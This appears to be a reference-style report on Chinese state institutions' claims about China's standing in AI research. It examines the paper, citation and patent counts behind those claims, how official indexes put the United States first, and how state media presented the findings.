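# What Chinese state institutions claim about China's lead in AI research

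## The institutions, their measures and the Tsinghua report of 2018

Since 2018 Chinese ministries, state research institutes, state universities and state media have published figures on how China ranks in artificial intelligence (AI) research. Some rank China first, based on its papers and patents, while others rank it second, behind the United States. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Since 2025 state media have also cited the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as proof that these export controls cannot stop Chinese innovation.

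The goal behind the rankings dates from 20 July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated into English in *Full Translation*. The plan called for Chinese AI to be in step with the world's most advanced by 2020, for some Chinese technologies to lead by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the value of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Its research targets had no such figures. Anyone who wanted to report that Chinese AI theory was nearing a "world-leading" level therefore had to choose a measure, and papers and patents are easy to count.

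The State Council also ranked China second in the world in both international papers and invention patents. It conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that the supply of top AI talent fell far short of demand. A year later, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked China first in both papers and patents and listed much the same weaknesses.

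### Who does the counting

Several ministries make AI policy. In a 2018 lecture to national legislators, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, named the planning, industry, science and education ministries. The lecture appears in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Government agencies such as the national patent office publish their own AI statistics.

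State-affiliated institutions are bodies that the state owns, runs or mainly funds but that are not ministries. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) works under the science ministry and compiles an index that puts the United States first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) describes it as an influential government think tank. According to *Fueling China's Innovation* (McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024), the State Council directly manages the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 115 research institutes and about 71,000 employees. The Academy produces AI papers that these rankings count and also helps to count them.

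Foreign companies took part in some of this work. CAICT wrote a 2018 survey of the world's AI industry with the US research firm Gartner. The Academy was a partner in a study by the Dutch publisher Elsevier. According to Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019), the study found that China published more AI papers than any other country from 2013 to 2017.

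State media, which the Communist Party or the state owns, mostly report the other institutions' counts. The main outlets here are the news agency Xinhua and the newspapers People's Daily, Global Times and China Daily.

### The report of July 2018

Tsinghua is a state university, and its China Institute for Science and Technology Policy released the *China AI Development Report 2018* on 13 July 2018. Xue Lan, who headed both the institute and the university's School of Public Policy and Management, presented it. The other speakers show how close the institute was to the government. According to Tsinghua University (2018), they included a former member of the Party leadership group at the science ministry and a former director of the Academy's computing institute. Xue told the audience that the data were first-hand and highly reliable. He also briefed the World Peace Forum, an international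 conference in Beijing, on the results.

An English edition followed in September. The invitation to its launch, Schwarzman College's *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), lists panellists from Siemens, Hitachi and Microsoft Research Asia, so the institute was addressing foreigners as well.

The Tsinghua report concluded that China had reached the top rank in AI and was in "a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. Allen, who made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials there, took the report as evidence that China's leaders believed they had already met their 2020 goal for the industry. Most readers learned of the report's detailed counts through news accounts, chiefly China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* and China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, which the patent office carries on its website.

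| Measure | China | United States | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 1997–2017 | 369,588 | 327,034 | China Banking News |
| Highly cited papers, no years given | 2,349 | 2,241 | China Banking News |
| "Hot" papers, no years given | 81 | 55 | China Banking News |
| AI researchers, end of 2017 | 18,232 | 28,536 | Allen |
| Top AI researchers | 977 | 5,518 | Allen |
| AI companies | 1,011 | 2,028 | China IP News |

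### Papers

Counting papers is the simplest form of bibliometrics, the measurement of research by its publications and the citations they receive. Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* reports that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.26 percent in 1997 to 27.68 percent in 2017. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, a Stanford-based survey that used Elsevier's Scopus database, supports the 2017 figure with an independent count, in which China's share rose from 10 percent in 2000 to 28 percent in 2018.

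Whether such a share ranks first depends partly on whether countries or regions are compared. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) treated Europe as one region and gave it the largest share of 2017 papers, also 28 percent.

The table's totals cover 21 years of output, over which China leads by 13 percent. Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, counted papers year by year in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* and reported that China passed the United States in annual AI papers as early as 2006. The change from "second" in the State Council's plan to "first" in the Tsinghua report is therefore very unlikely to reflect a shift in output between July 2017 and July 2018. It is more likely that the two rankings used different databases or counted different kinds of work as AI papers, but the State Council named no source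 for its ranking, so it is impossible to tell which.

Joint papers complicate the count further, because a paper with one author in Beijing and one in Boston usually counts toward both national totals. Allen quotes the Tsinghua report as finding that more than half of China's AI papers were international joint publications. That is hard to reconcile with Cady and Etzioni, who found US authors on only 5.6 percent of Chinese AI papers. Their method was crude (they sorted institutions mainly by web address and Chinese city names), but it would have to miss a great deal to explain a gap of that size. The Tsinghua figure may describe a narrower set of papers.

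### Highly cited papers and citation rates

A highly cited paper is among the most cited in its field and year. Most people who use the term mean the top 1 percent, but McFaul and colleagues call the top 10 percent "highly cited" and use "top-cited" for the top 1 percent.

Tsinghua's institute used the top 1 percent and took its fields from Essential Science Indicators (ESI), a citation database that sorts all of science into broad areas. Cady and Etzioni pointed out that the institute was therefore measuring AI papers against the whole of computer science. If AI papers as a group attract more citations than, for example, papers on databases, many of them will reach the top 1 percent without standing out within AI. Cady and Etzioni ranked AI papers only against other AI papers of the same year. By that method, the United States still led in the top 1 percent in 2018, and a linear trend through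 the previous five years had China overtaking it in 2025. They said they were unsure how the Tsinghua count worked in other respects.

On the institute's own measure, highly cited papers, China led the United States by 108, or about 5 percent, but it had published 13 percent more AI papers overall. Dividing the second row of the table by the first gives about 6.4 highly cited papers per thousand for China and 6.9 for the United States. The United Kingdom had a higher rate than either, at 8.4 (811 out of 96,536). China is therefore first in the number of highly cited papers, although a Chinese AI paper is less likely than an American one to be highly cited.

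The ratio is rough, because the paper totals run from 1997 to 2017 and the highly cited counts are undated. The two periods seem to differ. If "highly cited" means the top 1 percent, the world average should be about ten per thousand, yet all three countries fall short of it. ESI normally covers only about the latest ten years, which would account for much of the shortfall. In that case, the real gap between China and the United States is probably wider than 6.4 versus 6.9 per thousand. A larger share of China's papers is recent, so limiting both totals to the last decade would shrink the American total proportionally more and raise the American rate more than the Chinese one.

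Field-weighted citation impact is a measure designed to take size out of the comparison. It divides the citations a paper has received by the average for papers of the same field, year and type:

field-weighted citation impact = citations received ÷ average citations of comparable papers

A paper with 12 citations scores 1.5 if the average for its group is 8. A country's score is the mean over all its papers, and the world average is 1. A country whose papers were all exactly average would score 1 whether it published ten or ten thousand, but a count of highly cited papers grows with output even when the typical paper gets no better.

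### Patents

Patent rankings also depend on whether they count applications, grants or families. An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is a patent that an office has approved after examination. A family is all the filings, in one or more countries, that protect the same invention, so a company that files for one device in Beijing, Washington and Tokyo has three applications but one family.

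China IP News reported that China led the United States and Japan "by a small margin" and that the three together held 74 percent of the world's AI patents. It described the patents as "published", while a Xinhua text that China Daily ran as *China's AI industry set to post 75% growth* (2018) described them as "applied for". Patent offices usually publish an application before they decide on it, so both wordings suggest that the figures count applications. CAICT and Gartner also counted applications that year and found China ahead. In October, China's patent office, CNIPA (2018), instead counted AI patents granted in China. Tsinghua's margin was so small that counting grants or patent families instead of applications could reorder the top three.

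The institute's findings on who held the patents were less flattering. IBM, Microsoft and Samsung were the top three applicants worldwide, and State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, was fourth. In China, unlike elsewhere, companies filed fewer AI patents than universities and research institutes. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent trailed their foreign rivals in both patents and papers. The institute concluded that many research results were going unused in universities.

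### Researchers

The institute put the number of AI researchers worldwide at 204,575 at the end of 2017. The United States had 13.9 percent of them and China 8.9 percent, just ahead of India with 17,384 people. But China ranked eighth in top researchers, with 977 compared with 5,518 in the United States. About one in five American AI researchers was in the top group, compared with about one in nineteen Chinese researchers.

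Synced explains that the institute selected the top group by h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Because the index can only rise over a career, it favours countries whose researchers started early. China's surge in AI papers began only around 2001, so some of the gap in 2017 reflected a difference in researchers' ages.

People in the industry disagreed about how much the shortage of top researchers mattered. Allen cites the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that turning AI into products takes many capable researchers, not necessarily the very best. Many people Allen met in China expected the shortage to hold the country back. The ranking may be out of date. In March 2026, China Services Info's *China's top AI models match US peers* relayed a claim that China now has more top-tier AI researchers than the United States.

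### What the press took from it

Xinhua Silk Road's *China's AI industry gains momentum* (2018) carries the text that Xinhua released on 17 July. It opens with the size of China's AI market, which was 23.7 billion yuan in 2017 and was expected to grow 75 percent in 2018, and reports that China had received 60 percent of world AI investment since 2013. It then ranks China first in papers, highly cited papers and patents, and second in researchers. The last sentence mentions a need for basic research and top talent. The text omits the one-fifth figure and how narrow the patent lead was. China Daily ran the same text under the same title, and published a version of it again a month later.

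In Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Deng's *China's AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US* reported the one-fifth figure near the top and noted that China only narrowly led the United States and Japan in patents. The US news site Axios read the same figures as a warning to Americans that their "tenuous" lead in AI rested on talent while the money went to China. Axios put China's share of investment at two-thirds. Other accounts report 60 percent for 2013 to early 2018, and China Banking News reports 70 percent for 2017 alone.

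Xinhua, the state news agency, described the citation finding more exactly than the South China Morning Post or Axios did. It wrote that China had the most "highly cited papers", which is what the institute had counted. The South China Morning Post wrote that China ranked first in the "citation" of papers, and Axios wrote that it ranked first in the number of times its papers are cited. Both claims cover all of China's citations, and a lead of 108 papers in the top 1 percent does not establish them.

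Not every state outlet left out the bad news. China IP News wrote that China was "devoid of truly original, cutting-edge and symbolic research findings" and still behind in hardware and algorithms. At the end of the year, Huanqiu, a sister site of Global Times, relayed the survey by CAICT and Gartner in *2018世界人工智能发展蓝皮书* (2018), under a headline that ranked China second in the world. The article gives that rank for the number of AI companies, and reports in the same sentence that China had overtaken the United States in patent applications.

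## The claim that China leads in AI papers and patents

The case for ranking China first in AI research is much stronger than it was in 2018, when Tsinghua's institute found only modest leads in papers and patents. In May 2025, Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, published a white paper with newer figures on papers. It worked with the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence and Nature Research Intelligence, part of the publisher Springer Nature. According to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), the white paper found that China published 273,900 AI papers in 2024, 29 percent of the world total and more than four and a half times its 2015 output. It also found that China had overtaken the United States and the European Union combined by 2022.

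### Papers and citations

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also ranks China first, with 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.1 percent for Europe, 7.6 percent for India and 7.3 percent for the United States. China's share is far below Fudan's figure of 29 percent mainly because HAI could not assign a country to 39.3 percent of the publications. Without those, China's share rises to 29.2 percent and the American share to 12 percent.

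The two figures match so closely partly by luck, because the two teams counted different things. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications worldwide, fewer than the white paper counts for China alone. It included only English-language work in computer science. The white paper focuses on the use of AI in the sciences, so its count probably includes many papers from other fields that apply AI. Since China leads under both definitions, the two figures together are better evidence of its lead than either one alone.

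Sources disagree about when that lead began. The white paper dates it to 2018, but Tsinghua's institute had already ranked China first on papers up to 2017, and Cady and Etzioni dated the change to 2006. The white paper may count the European Union as a single competitor, which would make China reach first place later.

China leads in citations to AI papers across all venues but narrowly trails the United States in top journals. The white paper, which uses Springer Nature's Nature Index, gives American papers 42.9 percent of the citations to AI papers in top journals in 2024 and Chinese papers 40.2 percent. In 2020 the United States had about twice as many as China, 302,200 against 144,800. Stanford HAI's index, which does not limit its count to top journals, gives China 20.6 percent of citations, Europe 19.5 percent and the United States 12.6 percent.

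The white paper also credits Chinese research with 41.6 percent of the citations in patents, government policies and clinical trials, far more than any other country's. That share may be high partly because Chinese inventors file most of the world's AI patents and may tend to cite Chinese papers.

China leads in total citations because it publishes more papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of publications gives about 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States, so the average American paper drew roughly one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This ratio is cruder than field-weighted citation impact, and publications not assigned to a country could distort it. But it agrees with the 2018 Tsinghua figures, in which China also led in number but not in rate.

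### The forecast for 2025

Cady and Etzioni forecast in 2019 that China would take the lead in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers in 2025. The AI Index can only partly test this forecast, because its data stop at 2024 and it tracks the 100 most-cited papers of each year, while 1 percent of 2024's publications would be nearly 2,600. Joint papers again count for both countries.

| Year of publication | United States | China | US lead |
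|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The American lead shrank by nearly nine papers a year. At that pace, China would be ahead among papers published in 2025, so the forecast looks about right if the top 100 follows the same trend as the top 1 percent. The 2024 figures could still change as those papers gather citations.

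China may already be ahead if its total includes Hong Kong. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, the combined total would exceed the American one.

The gap may have closed faster than Chinese research improved. Between 2021 and 2023, China gained one paper in the top 100 and the United States lost 14. Companies produced 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, although they built over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. If American companies have stopped publishing their best work, the United States would fall in this ranking even if it did as much research as before. The index does not break down the companies' decline by country, so it is hard to say how much of the American decline this explains.

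### What CAICT counts

CAICT mostly measures industry, not research. Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the AI industry, counts more than 6,000 Chinese AI companies at the end of 2025. It estimates the core industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024 and forecasts 1.2 trillion for 2025, which is above the State Council's target for 2030. CAICT also tested leading models on its own benchmark, Fangsheng. One of its few paper counts covers a type of robot-control model. The number of papers on Google Scholar matching the term "End-to-end VLA" rose from over 600 to over 1,700 in less than a year, but this count doesn't separate China from other countries.

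Model counts are the best known of these industry figures. According to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai announced in July 2025 that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40 percent. CAICT's own figures in the same article give China smaller shares of AI companies (about 5,100 of 35,000, or 15 percent) and of "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars (71 of 271).

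The number of models is a poor measure of research, because a minor variant counts as much as a new design. CAICT itself noted in January 2026 that far fewer companies were still developing base models, the general-purpose models that others build on. The curated list of notable models that the AI Index uses has 50 from the United States and 30 from China for 2025.

### The 60 percent claim

On 24 April 2025, Shen Changyu, head of China's patent office (CNIPA), told a government press conference that China held 60 percent of the world's AI patents. CCTV (2025), the state broadcaster, reported that he credited the figure to an unnamed report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency.

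Global Times' *China becomes world's top holder of AI patents* (2025) named WIPO in its headline and quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who saw the patents as a sign that China could better withstand foreign technology restrictions. *China leads in global AI patents* (Yang, 2025), published in China Daily the same day, attributed its figure of "about 60 percent" to CCTV and did not mention WIPO.

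Other Chinese bodies then repeated the number:

- In September 2025 CNIPA gave it at a conference, as Xinhua's *China Leads Global Core Digital Economy Patents in 2024* (2025) reported, without crediting WIPO.
- In October Shen repeated it at a forum in Shanghai. China Daily's *China leads AI patents with a unique governance model* (2025) added that China held 1.5 times more AI patents than all other countries combined, which is the same figure in another form (60 divided by 40).
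- In November the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies included it in a report, according to APP's *China becomes world's largest AI patent holder* (2025).
- In April 2026 the National Data Administration put it in its annual report on digital development, which Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) summarised.

The share did not change in a year when AI patenting grew quickly, so these bodies were probably copying one number rather than making new counts.

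It is doubtful that the 60 percent figure comes from WIPO. The obvious candidate for the source is WIPO's 2024 report on AI patents, but that report covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Fortune (2024) gives the report's totals for the previous decade as over 38,200 inventions from China and nearly 6,300 from the United States. WIPO later put the world total for the same decade at less than 57,000, so China's share was above two-thirds, not 60 percent. WIPO also helped organise the Shanghai forum at which Shen repeated the claim, but its account of the event, *AI and other digital technologies are now the key drivers of innovation*, does not include the figure.

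It is also unclear what the 60 percent counts. Shen called China the largest "holder" of AI patents, which suggests granted patents that are still in force. But *China leads world with over 1.57 million AI patents* (APP, 2025) reports that by 9 April 2025, two weeks before he spoke, China had filed 1,576,379 AI patent applications, or 38.58 percent of the world total. Xu Shan, a CAICT official, explained this success to Chinese media. *China Ramps Up AI Innovation as DeepSeek Spurs Global Model Competition* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives the same share and credits it to CCTV, so the state broadcaster apparently carried both the 60 percent and 38.58 percent figures within a month. In May, the state planning agency also put China's share of applications at almost 40 percent, according to Yicai Global (2025).

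China could hold both 38.58 percent of all applications and 60 percent of all patents only if its applications succeeded about 2.4 times as often as everyone else's. The little evidence available suggests that they succeed less often. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay cites China's industry ministry for a grant rate of 32 percent for AI patents, and puts the rate at 55 percent for all Chinese patents and 70 percent for Japanese ones.

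More likely, the 60 percent figure covers a single recent year. Stanford HAI counted AI patents by grant year and found that China's share rose from under 20 percent to 74.2 percent over the past decade, so it must have passed 60 percent in between. Shen's figure may therefore be an older count of one year's grants that officials later described as China's share of all AI patents, though this is a guess without the original report.

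### Newer counts of patents

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) has a clearer method. It counted published patent families, which can consist entirely of unexamined applications. WIPO found more than 56,000 generative AI families published worldwide in 2024 and 2025, over 43,000 of them from China. People's Daily's *世界知识产权组织：中国生成式人工智能专利数量全球领跑* (2026) put China's share at nearly 77 percent, which matches WIPO's counts, but called the families "patents".

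| China's share | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | AI patents "held", method unknown | not given | CCTV |
| 38.58% | AI patent applications | up to April 2025 | APP |
| 74.2% | AI patent grants | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| about 77% | generative AI patent families | published 2024–2025 | People's Daily |

China ranks first in every row. The officials who claim 60 percent could have claimed a higher share by citing Stanford HAI's count of recent patent grants.

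China's patent office can influence these totals somewhat by speeding up examination. In CNIPA's *IP Protection Enhanced to Promote Tech Innovation* (2025), an interview from China Daily, Shen said that the office's regional centres had received 46,000 requests for early examination of AI patents in 2024, and that 31,000 patents had gone through expedited examination. If CNIPA and Stanford HAI define AI patents the same way, those 31,000 equal nearly a third of China's 98,000 grants that year.

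### What the patents are worth

Owners pay to file in several countries when they expect an invention to sell there, so foreign filings are a rough sign of commercial value. Chinese applicants mostly file at home. BusinessDay reports that 7.3 percent of Chinese generative AI filings between 2014 and 2023 went abroad. WIPO found that only about 9 percent of all generative AI patent families published worldwide in 2025 had reached a second jurisdiction, which it attributed partly to China's preference for domestic filing. Some of the rest will still be filed abroad, since applicants often file at home first. A Chinese company that sells only in China also has little reason to pay for foreign protection, even for a good invention.

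Analysts also count how often later patents cite an earlier one, and take citations as a sign that the earlier invention was useful. By Stanford HAI's count, American patents received 51.9 percent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

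Citation totals favour the United States partly because its patents are older. Its share of grants peaked in 2015, while most Chinese patents have had little time to be cited. The share of patents with no citations is a fairer measure because Stanford HAI compared patents at the same age. On that measure, China is close to South Korea, at 42 percent, and level with the rest of the world outside the main patenting countries, with the United States as the exception.

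National habits also affect the result, since patents everywhere mostly cite others from the same country. Stanford HAI noted that researchers dispute how well citations track technological impact. It also found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. American applicants and examiners evidently find much relevant work in China.

Even a perfect measure of patent quality would miss much AI research. WIPO found that OpenAI, whose ChatGPT set off the generative AI boom, had only 35 patent filings by late 2025 and seemed to rely on trade secrets instead. The electricity company State Grid had 1,144 generative AI patent families. The Japanese company SoftBank published nearly 3,000, almost all in 2025, which alone moved Japan from fourth place to third.

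CNIPA classes better patents as "high-value" invention patents, but this category does little to separate good AI patents from bad ones. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report *В Китае доля действующих патентов на изобретения в сфере информационных технологий* (2026), a patent can qualify if its owner has patent protection abroad, has kept the patent in force for more than ten years or has won a national science or patent prize. A patent also qualifies if it belongs to one of the "strategic emerging industries", which include next-generation information technology, where CNIPA places AI. An AI patent can therefore be high-value because of its subject alone. China had 2.36 million high-value patents at the end of June 2026, and more than 70 percent of them were in strategic emerging industries.

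At his April 2025 press conference, Shen described a crackdown on bad filings by people who tried to register "DeepSeek" and similar names as trademarks. This crackdown has no bearing on the quality of AI patents.

### How state media reported the AI Index

When the AI Index came out in April 2026, Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) opened by reporting that China leads in publication volume, citation counts, total patent output and industrial robot installations. The index includes all four findings. However, Stanford HAI (2026) lists them in its own summary after crediting the United States, in the same sentence, with more top-tier models and "higher-impact patents". The full index also presents China's leads in research volume alongside the American lead in patent impact, and still has the United States ahead in the 100 most-cited papers.

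In China Daily, Cheng (2026) called the report a turning point that signalled the end of a long-assumed American lead in AI. That is only slightly stronger than Stanford HAI's statement that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". But Cheng's evidence in the opening paragraphs is the narrowing gap between the two countries' models, and the index's counts of papers and patents cannot establish a lead in models.

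## Official Chinese assessments that put the United States first

In late 2018, Tan Tieniu told the Standing Committee of China's national legislature that the situation of Chinese AI was heartening and its outlook promising, but that "the gaps are not small", according to DigiChina's translation of his lecture. Tan was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a professor of computer vision. His assessment was less flattering than that of Tsinghua's institute, which had ranked China first in papers and patents a few months earlier.

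### Tan's figures

Citing Elsevier's Scopus database, Tan told the legislators that China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in field-weighted citation impact. The rank makes China's score sound worse than it was. According to Caixin Global's report on Elsevier's own study, Chinese AI papers scored 0.96 in 2017, just under the world average and up from 0.72 in 2013. American papers scored 1.49, down from a peak of 1.96 in 2014. Some of the 33 countries ahead of China may have published very little, since a small country with a few good papers can outrank it on this measure. Still, the American score was about one and a half times the Chinese one.

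Tan's second comparison put China further behind. To assess basic research, he and his colleagues searched the journals of the Science Citation Index and the main AI conferences for keywords that included "deep learning", "general intelligence", "brain-like intelligence" and "human-machine games". They counted the papers that met the Academy's "SCI Level 1" standard, apparently the top tier of its own journal ranking. The United States had 1,325 such papers and China 248, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. The United States had 4,804 authors and China 2,267, a ratio of only 2.1 to 1. If both counts cover the same body of work, the United States produced about two and a half times as many top papers per author, so a shortage of researchers explains less than half of the gap.

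The choice of keywords probably widened the gap. Tan said in the same lecture that Chinese companies were at the global forefront of facial and speech recognition, but the keywords he listed included neither field. He also gave no years for the papers and did not explain how a standard for journals applied to conference papers. The figures therefore cover selected frontier topics and are of little use for judging AI research as a whole.

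### The science ministry's report of 2019

In May 2019 a research centre that the science ministry had founded the year before published a comparison of AI in China and the United States, which Xing (2019) reported in the China Daily article *Experts say more work needed on AI*. The centre counted about 74,000 AI papers by Chinese researchers from 2013 to 2018 and 52,000 by American ones. But it put the United States ahead in citation impact, number of patents and the scale of companies and funds, and found that China lacked basic theoretical research.

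The patent finding contradicts the Tsinghua ranking from a year earlier. Xing does not say which patents the centre counted. Tan said in his lecture that China had overtaken the United States in new AI patents in 2012. If he was right, a count of recent applications would have put China first, as Tsinghua's did, so the centre probably counted something else, such as grants, inventions protected in several countries, or all patents still in force, including older American ones.

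Li Xiuquan, the centre's deputy director, said that Chinese AI research was largely confined to universities and that few results reached the market. Li now heads a research centre at ISTIC, the science ministry's information institute, and speaks for the index that is now the most detailed official comparison of the two countries.

### ISTIC's index

ISTIC, which compiles the Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University, published the seventh edition on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The fullest account is Liu Yin (2026), *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. The index scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five dimensions: basic support; resources and environment; research and development; industry and applications; and international cooperation.

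The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49. The United States has come first in all seven editions, and China has come second in the last six. China also ranked second in each of the five dimensions, including research. Its overall score is slightly closer to that of the United States than to that of the third-place country, which scored about 40.

ISTIC found several Chinese strengths. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of models other developers had built on them. Leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much as American ones for the same amount of text. China also shipped 88.7 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025.

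Another claimed strength is efficient use of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. ISTIC divided each model's score on an "intelligence index" by the compute used to train it, and found representative Chinese models 30.4 percent more efficient on average than leading American ones. This ratio favours smaller models, because scores usually rise much more slowly than compute. For example, a model that scores 50 after 5 units of training compute has a ratio of 10, while a better model that scores 60 after 10 units has a ratio of 6. Chinese developers may well use compute more efficiently, but developers with less of it would tend to do well on this measure anyway.

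Li Xiuquan listed China's weaknesses as high-performance compute and original innovation in the foundations of AI. China had fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences and less AI compute than the United States, and the American lead in AI venture capital had grown. In 2025, the United States received more than 80 percent of the world's venture investment in compute infrastructure.

ISTIC treats patents differently from the patent office, which claims that China holds 60 percent of the world total. One of ISTIC's indicators is AI patents granted per person, so China needs about four times as many patents as the United States to match it on that measure. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2025) reported that the previous edition placed China behind in "high-value" patents. ISTIC must define that term more strictly than the patent office does.

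### Leading in papers but not in highly cited ones

The 2025 edition also found that China had ranked first for five years running in papers at top AI journals and conferences, and that its output there had doubled since 2019. This is consistent with the shortage of highly cited papers that ISTIC reported a year later, because reviewers accept conference papers before anyone has cited them, and only a small share go on to attract many citations. Suppose China publishes 1,000 papers and 3 percent become highly cited, while the United States publishes 600 and 6 percent do. China would have 400 more papers overall, but only 30 highly cited ones to the United States' 36.

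The 2025 edition combined journals and conferences, while the weakness reported in the 2026 edition concerns conferences alone. Some of China's lead may therefore come from journals.

### Why the scores do not give a date

The United States' lead over China was 22.02 points for 2023, 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. It has shrunk by about two points a year, and at that rate China would draw level around 2034.

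That date would mean little, even if the trend rested on more than three points. Such indexes usually score each country relative to the best performer, and ISTIC's seems to do the same. The American score rose by only 0.47 points in 2025, although Liu Yin describes that year's growth in compute spending as explosive and the American expansion as by far the fastest. On a relative scale, if American compute grows from 100 units to 200 and Chinese compute from 50 to 100, China scores 50 both times, even though the absolute gap doubles.

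Relative scores are also capped, so once China leads on an indicator, further progress there cannot raise its score. It can catch up only on indicators where it still trails, such as venture capital, where the gap is widening. A tie in total score would not mean equality in research, because China could make up for weaker papers with points for industry or international cooperation.

### Research Fronts

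The Academy also works with the data company Clarivate on *Research Fronts*, an annual report that compares countries across all of science. Clarivate's *Twelfth Annual “Research Fronts Report” Highlights Hot and Emerging Fields* explains the method. A research front is a group of highly cited papers that later papers often cite together, which suggests that they deal with the same problem. For the 2025 edition, analysts started with more than 12,000 fronts from 2019 to 2024, picked out 110 "hot" and 18 "emerging" ones in 11 broad fields, and compared how much each country had contributed to them.

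The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2025 Research Fronts Released* (2025) ranked the United States first in more than 50 percent of the fronts and China first in more than 40 percent, but China came first in six of the 11 fields and the United States in five. *China narrows US' scientific research lead* (Li, 2025) gives the ranks that explain the difference. The United States was second in every field it did not win, while China was fourth in clinical medicine and fifth in astronomy and astrophysics. China had gained quickly since the 2024 edition, in which the United States came first in seven fields and China led just over 30 percent of the fronts, according to China Daily.

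The report does not treat AI as a separate field. Much of the core work presumably falls under information science, where China ranked first, but that field also covers other kinds of computing, and a lot of AI research falls under other fields. More than half of the emerging fronts involved AI, and in clinical medicine four of the seven emerging fronts concerned the use of large language models in health care. China's first place in information science is therefore good evidence of strength in computing research, but not a ranking in AI.

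The Academy and Clarivate plan to release the 2026 edition on 9 December 2026, according to ScienceNet's *2026研究前沿发布暨研讨会* (2026). Clarivate's latest list of highly cited researchers, which also covers all fields, came out in November and shows a wider American lead. Researchers in the United States took 37 percent of the places and those in mainland China took 21 percent, according to Wang and Wan's *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布* (2026).

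### Xi Jinping on the gaps

Xi Jinping is the most senior official to acknowledge the gaps. On 25 April 2025, the day after the head of the patent office made the 60 percent claim, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI. According to the official account, which Xinhua released the next day, he praised a leap in China's overall strength in AI but conceded that weaknesses remained in basic theory and key core technologies. He told officials to face the gaps squarely and redouble their efforts, and called for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software. The State Council had named basic theory and high-end chips as weaknesses in 2017.

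The passage on the gaps names no country and gives no figures, so it does not show how far behind Xi thought China was. By July 2026 he sounded more confident about science in general. China Science Daily (2026) quotes him as saying that China was moving ever faster from participant in world science to pioneer and leader.

### How newspapers reported the index

Liu Yin's article gives the American lead in its first paragraph and the weaknesses further down, although its headline says only that China and the United States are both in the top tier. The short Xinhua dispatch by Liu Zhen and Dong Xue (2026), which has the same main title, omits both the lead and the weaknesses. It describes the five dimensions and the 46 countries, then moves on to global trends such as energy supply. The Hangzhou newspaper Meiri Shangbao (2026) began its headline with "US first, China second" and opened the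 article with Xi's speech to the conference.

Censorship is unlikely to explain Xinhua's silence, since the science ministry's own newspaper printed the ranking on the same day. More often, editors chose a favourable headline and left the ranking in the text. Xinmin Evening News presented the 2025 index under a headline about China's role in open-source AI. Science and Technology Daily's article on *Research Fronts*, *我国6个领域研究前沿热度指数,排名世界第一* (Lu, 2025), announces China's six first places in its title and reports in the text that the United States ranked first overall. People who saw only the headlines could easily have missed that these institutions put China second.

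### Candour or a case for funding

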